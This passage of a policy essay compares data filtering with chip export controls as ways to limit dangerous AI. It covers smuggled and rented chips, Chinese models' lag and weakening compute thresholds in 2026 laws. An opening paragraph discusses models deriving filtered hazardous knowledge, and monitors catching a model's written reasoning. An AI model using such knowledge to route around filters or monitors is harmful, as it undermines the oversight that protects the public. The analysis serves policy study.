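Critics argue that a capable model can work out what the filter removed. This is the derivation problem Gupta and colleagues raised, and the Kimi result supports it for hacking. Advocates can reply that Rathi and Radford found filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn a skill from the few examples a filter misses. They add that a model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer writes out many steps, which gives a monitor more to catch. That helps only when the developer runs the model and can read those steps.

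A user can also supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics, prevented this, but no model withstood both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. They underrate how much a model can help by explaining a technical paper to someone who could not follow it alone.

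Some critics argue that a developer doesn't need to filter its training data if its monitors can stop a model from misusing retrieved text. This is a reasonable point about models that stay on a company's servers, although monitors can fail, and a filter would then limit the damage. The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can run without a monitor.

Defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the public and a complete one for trusted users. Instead of training a second model from scratch, the developer could teach the removed material to a copy of the filtered one with fairly little extra training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive text in a database that the model can consult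 only for trusted users. Neither arrangement works for open-weight models, because the developer can't control who downloads them.

The hardest objection to answer is that not all developers filter their data. Some have yet to filter for specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves the detection of individual harms to future work. Filtering is inexpensive enough that a government could require it without much burden on developers, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose, but the requirement would bind only developers in that government's jurisdiction. Someone looking for a hacking assistant can skip Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

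## What controls on computing power have achieved, compared with data controls

A filtering requirement binds only the developers a government can reach. Export controls on chips are meant to affect developers elsewhere, and the United States has applied them to China since October 2022. Their effects over four years of enforcement can be compared with the shorter, patchier record of data controls.

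### Four years of export controls

In October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and of chipmaking equipment. It acted without its allies, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip that had slower links to other chips and fell just within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, rewrote the limits in October 2023 to cover the H800, and in December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

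The policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips under a worldwide tier system and controlled some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April BIS had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA made for China, and NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge. The government reversed that decision in July, and NVIDIA agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said NVIDIA could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25 percent share.

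Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting chips over the internet from data centres outside China, such as those in Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials began mapping these rentals in August 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them. On 19 November, BIS issued a rule against large rentals (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

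The new limit applies when a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating in these units is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For NVIDIA's H100, that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need eight months for the training run in the earlier example, which 6,000 H100s could finish in one month. A developer could perhaps rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, but would struggle to combine them into one run.

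### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Many restricted chips reached China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, that the total exceeds 1.5 gigawatts of NVIDIA chips. At the power draw of an H100 server, that would be about 1.2 million chips, enough for about 200 copies of the 6,000-chip cluster. The number of chips would be smaller if the estimate includes power for cooling or if most of the chips are newer models, which draw more power. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) also describes a trade worth billions of dollars.

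*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. American authorities are investigating whether it also smuggled chips into China. NVIDIA's chief executive had said there was no evidence of chip diversion while lobbying to sell more chips to China. A chokepoint with one dominant supplier has a weakness that the five tests don't cover, because the supplier earns money from every chip that gets through.

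China's own factories have not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce at most 200,000 that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, half the number of H100s that 1.5 gigawatts would power. Controls on manufacturing equipment are one reason output is low. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) forecasts that Chinese companies will remain short of chips for two or three years but will have better odds of catching up after that.

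### How far Chinese models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the best recent measure of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It takes each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 in the summer and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

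The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which led open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, narrower than the six to ten months in its earlier evaluations. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 about level on cybersecurity with a closed model released four months earlier, and overall with one released six months earlier.

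The size of the measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. None of these measures includes the stronger models that some labs hold back.

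Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every frontier model since 2023, while Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. All of these measurements cover only the period after the first controls, so there is no period without controls to compare them with.

### Why the gap does not measure the controls

A gap of three or seven months is the net result of a shortage of chips and everything Chinese developers do to make up for it. A rough calculation can separate the two. The compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and better algorithms were worth a further doubling about every nine months, according to research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Fourfold growth a year is a doubling every six months. Together with the better algorithms, it doubles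 a leading developer's effective compute every 3.6 months:

1 / (1/6 + 1/9) = 3.6

Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. With effective compute doubling every 3.6 months, a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms should trail by about a year. The measured gaps of three to seven months correspond to only about two to four times less effective compute.

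Epoch AI considers distillation the best candidate to explain the rest. It estimates that training on a stronger model's answers might cut the compute a developer needs several times over, though it calls the evidence patchy. It is more sceptical that copied methods are the explanation, since rivals with more chips can copy Chinese developers' methods too. Chinese developers may have been benefiting from other companies' compute, so a government that looked only at the three-month gap might underestimate how much chips matter.

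Money also explains part of the shortage. MiniMax and Zhipu AI are small compared with Anthropic and could not have matched its spending even if they had been free to buy any chip. A model can also trail by several months without export controls. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

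A lag of the same length can also mean a larger gap in ability than it used to. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before, so by that measure a three-month lag now covers as much progress as a 21-month lag did earlier.

### Did the controls work?

The best evidence that the controls worked is how much effort Chinese companies put into evading them. They would have little reason to buy smuggled chips, or to train models in Malaysia, if equally good chips were available at home. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The controls also limit how many users a developer can serve and how many experiments it can run, which benchmark scores don't measure. Supporters can add that the large leaks show poor enforcement and are weak evidence of how a well-enforced control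 would perform. Renting chips was also legal until November 2026.

Critics can reply that four years of controls have left China a few months behind, and that the gap has narrowed on several measures. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model rivalling the best American ones. The two are not quite comparable, because the Moonshot model did well on general benchmarks but government testers found it well behind at hacking. Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity still fits Amodei's range. SemiAnalysis describes the gap as moving in cycles, in which the leading companies jump ahead and the others then copy them, so a narrow gap at one moment doesn't prove a trend.

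The critics' argument about efficiency is stronger. A shortage of chips gave Chinese developers a reason to train models with less computation, and they published many of their methods, which anyone can now use. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took a tenth as much computation as OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. The shortage may also have strengthened Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from NVIDIA.

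The controls probably made Chinese models later and more expensive, but they did not keep China from building models close to the frontier. They also did not slow the frontier itself, because American companies bought the chips that Chinese companies could not. The controls therefore provide almost no evidence about what would happen if a government rationed chips to the leading developers, as the proposed compute reserve would.

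### Why training thresholds are weakening

Compute thresholds depend on training compute being a fair guide to a model's abilities. Epoch AI's database shows that this connection has become loose. The scores below combine many benchmarks into one index, and the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
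| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which is far more capable and was trained with a fifth of the computation, is below it. Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much computation as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only slightly higher.

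Cheaper training accounts for some of this. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, a developer in December 2026 will need about 10^24 operations to train a model as capable as one that took 10^25 in June 2024, when EU legislators adopted the AI Act. Ball estimates that any given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, counting falling chip prices. A fixed threshold therefore misses more models of a given ability every year, though it also catches more models in total as developers spend more.

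Post-training now accounts for more of the improvement in models than it did when the EU drafted its threshold. Pretraining then took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to an essay by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. OpenAI later probably added less than a tenth to GPT-4o's training compute to turn it into the reasoning model o1, and the score on graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent. o1 also computes for longer on each question, so training alone doesn't explain the gain. Two leading open-weight models of 2026 also came from further training of existing models. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) quotes Z.AI as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes that model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

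The EU counts post-training compute toward its threshold, so the threshold will work better if post-training comes to use as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training started at a tenth of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase would make the two equal.

Compute thresholds leave out some computation entirely. A developer may train a separate model to score its main model's practice attempts, and Epoch AI notes that the rules do not count the computation spent on that scoring model. Thresholds also exclude the computation a model uses after its release, even though a coding assistant that can search files, run programs and try again is far more useful than the same model without those tools.

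Computation after release weakens training thresholds but not necessarily chip controls, because running a model still requires chips. For a popular model, serving users can take several orders of magnitude more computation than training. However, a regulator would find this computation harder to monitor, because users' requests can be spread over many small clusters, while a large training run needs its chips together. Epoch AI still recommends keeping compute thresholds as a first filter.

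### Data and compute on the same tests

The table applies the five chokepoint tests to the results of attempts to use each control. It also covers speed, leakage and the burden on people who were not the target.

| Test | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Removing the 8 percent of educational web text covered by opt-outs left small models' general scores unchanged, though medical knowledge suffered | No Chinese company has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, but several have come within months with far fewer chips |
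| Detectable | Getty could not establish how many of its pictures Stability had used | Researchers found traces of banned chips in Chinese models, but only after the models existed |
| Deniable | The opt-out by *The New York Times* removed only about a quarter of the matching documents from one dataset | Chinese companies legally rented restricted chips abroad until November 2026 |
| Measurable | One corpus is 12.5 trillion tokens or more than 15 trillion, depending on how its text is split | BIS set a numerical limit for rented chips, though training totals have become a poor guide to ability |
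| Few suppliers | One web archive drew on 40.2 million hosts in a month; Google and OpenAI quickly left Scale AI | NVIDIA had more than 90 percent of the market for data centre graphics processors in the early 2020s |
| Speed of effect | Regulators halted some training on personal data within weeks, but Meta still released new models | The first controls took effect at once, but BIS took four years to restrict rentals |
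| Leakage abroad | Getty dropped its training claim because it had no evidence of training in Britain | Smuggled and rented chips are probably almost half of China's AI compute, by Grunewald's estimate |
| Cost to bystanders | Licence fees and lawsuits fell hardest on small firms, and Ross closed; Evo 2's missing viral data also deprived vaccine designers | Cloud companies had $12.58 billion of business delayed or cancelled after the November rule, and buyers in five more countries need licences |

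Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports the traces of banned chips, which are from NVIDIA's Blackwell series. Such traces can show which chips a developer used but not where the chips were, so they cannot distinguish smuggling from a rental that was legal at the time. The $12.58 billion is SemiAnalysis's count for roughly the first two weeks after the rule, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may go ahead once companies obtain licences.

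Compute is a better chokepoint than data on supply and measurement, as Sastry and colleagues predicted, but controls on it leak much more than their account of buildings and power connections might suggest. A smuggled chip falls behind within a few years, so a developer that wants to keep up has to smuggle the next generation too, which gives the controlling government another chance to enforce its rules. Old textbooks, by contrast, remain useful for training. guywj describes this as the difference between a flow of advanced chips and a stock of published text.

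The comparison is also somewhat unfair to data controls. The American government has spent four years enforcing chip controls and has revised them repeatedly, while nobody has made a comparable effort with data. Data controls so far have consisted of private lawsuits, website settings, a European database right that owners seldom enforced, and a few privacy orders, most of which lasted less than a year. Chip controls may look more effective partly because a government tried harder. But it was able to try because it could put pressure on a handful of companies, and no similar group of companies controls the supply of text.

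### Rules that combine data and compute

A single rule can take both data and compute into account. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations, but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A rule based only on compute or only on data would not pick out a small but dangerous specialised model without also catching many harmless ones.

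The DNA model Evo 2 would have exceeded the order's threshold for biological models but not its general one. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so by the European Commission's formula its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the biological threshold and far below the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the Arc Institute released the model.

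A developer of general models could easily have avoided the biological threshold. If DeepSeek had added all 9.3 trillion letters of Evo 2's data to its own 33 trillion tokens, biological sequences would have made up only 22 percent of the mixture. The model would not have been trained "mainly" on them, so the higher threshold would have applied. A rule based on the amount of sensitive data instead of its share would close this gap, but a regulator would then need to inspect every large developer's training data.

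The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data towards its threshold, a rule the 2023 American executive order lacked. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic text for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about a quarter of the model's pretraining compute budget. Without such a rule, a developer could shift part of a model's compute into data preparation and report a smaller total.

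Chip controls and limits on distillation also reinforce each other. If distillation has reduced a tenfold shortage of compute to the equivalent of a two- to fourfold one, a company that loses access to stronger models' answers would face more of the original shortage. The delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 may be an early example, but the evidence is weak because it is only one model and the delay has several possible causes.

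### What the laws of 2026 rely on

Legislators have mostly used compute to decide which developers a law covers, and then regulated those developers' conduct. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and gives its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test is a step towards Ball's proposal to regulate companies instead of models. New York has moved its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closer to the Californian law. Both laws require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither limits how many chips a company may use or what it may train on.

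The bill that New York's legislature originally passed also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, so the source of the training data could bring a fairly small model within the law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, judged later training by compute alone. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

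These laws regulate data mainly by requiring disclosure. California's AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, regardless of model size. The EU likewise requires a summary of training content for general-purpose models, including those below the 10^25 threshold. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would write control over rented chips into statute and relies on hardware controls alone.

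Compute thresholds may let capable models through. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 would have fallen below California's threshold, and Kimi K2 Thinking below both California's and the EU's. Developers would still have to provide training data summaries for models they offer in those markets. But lawmakers have so far used compute thresholds, which are becoming less accurate, to decide which models are subject to the duties that matter most for safety.
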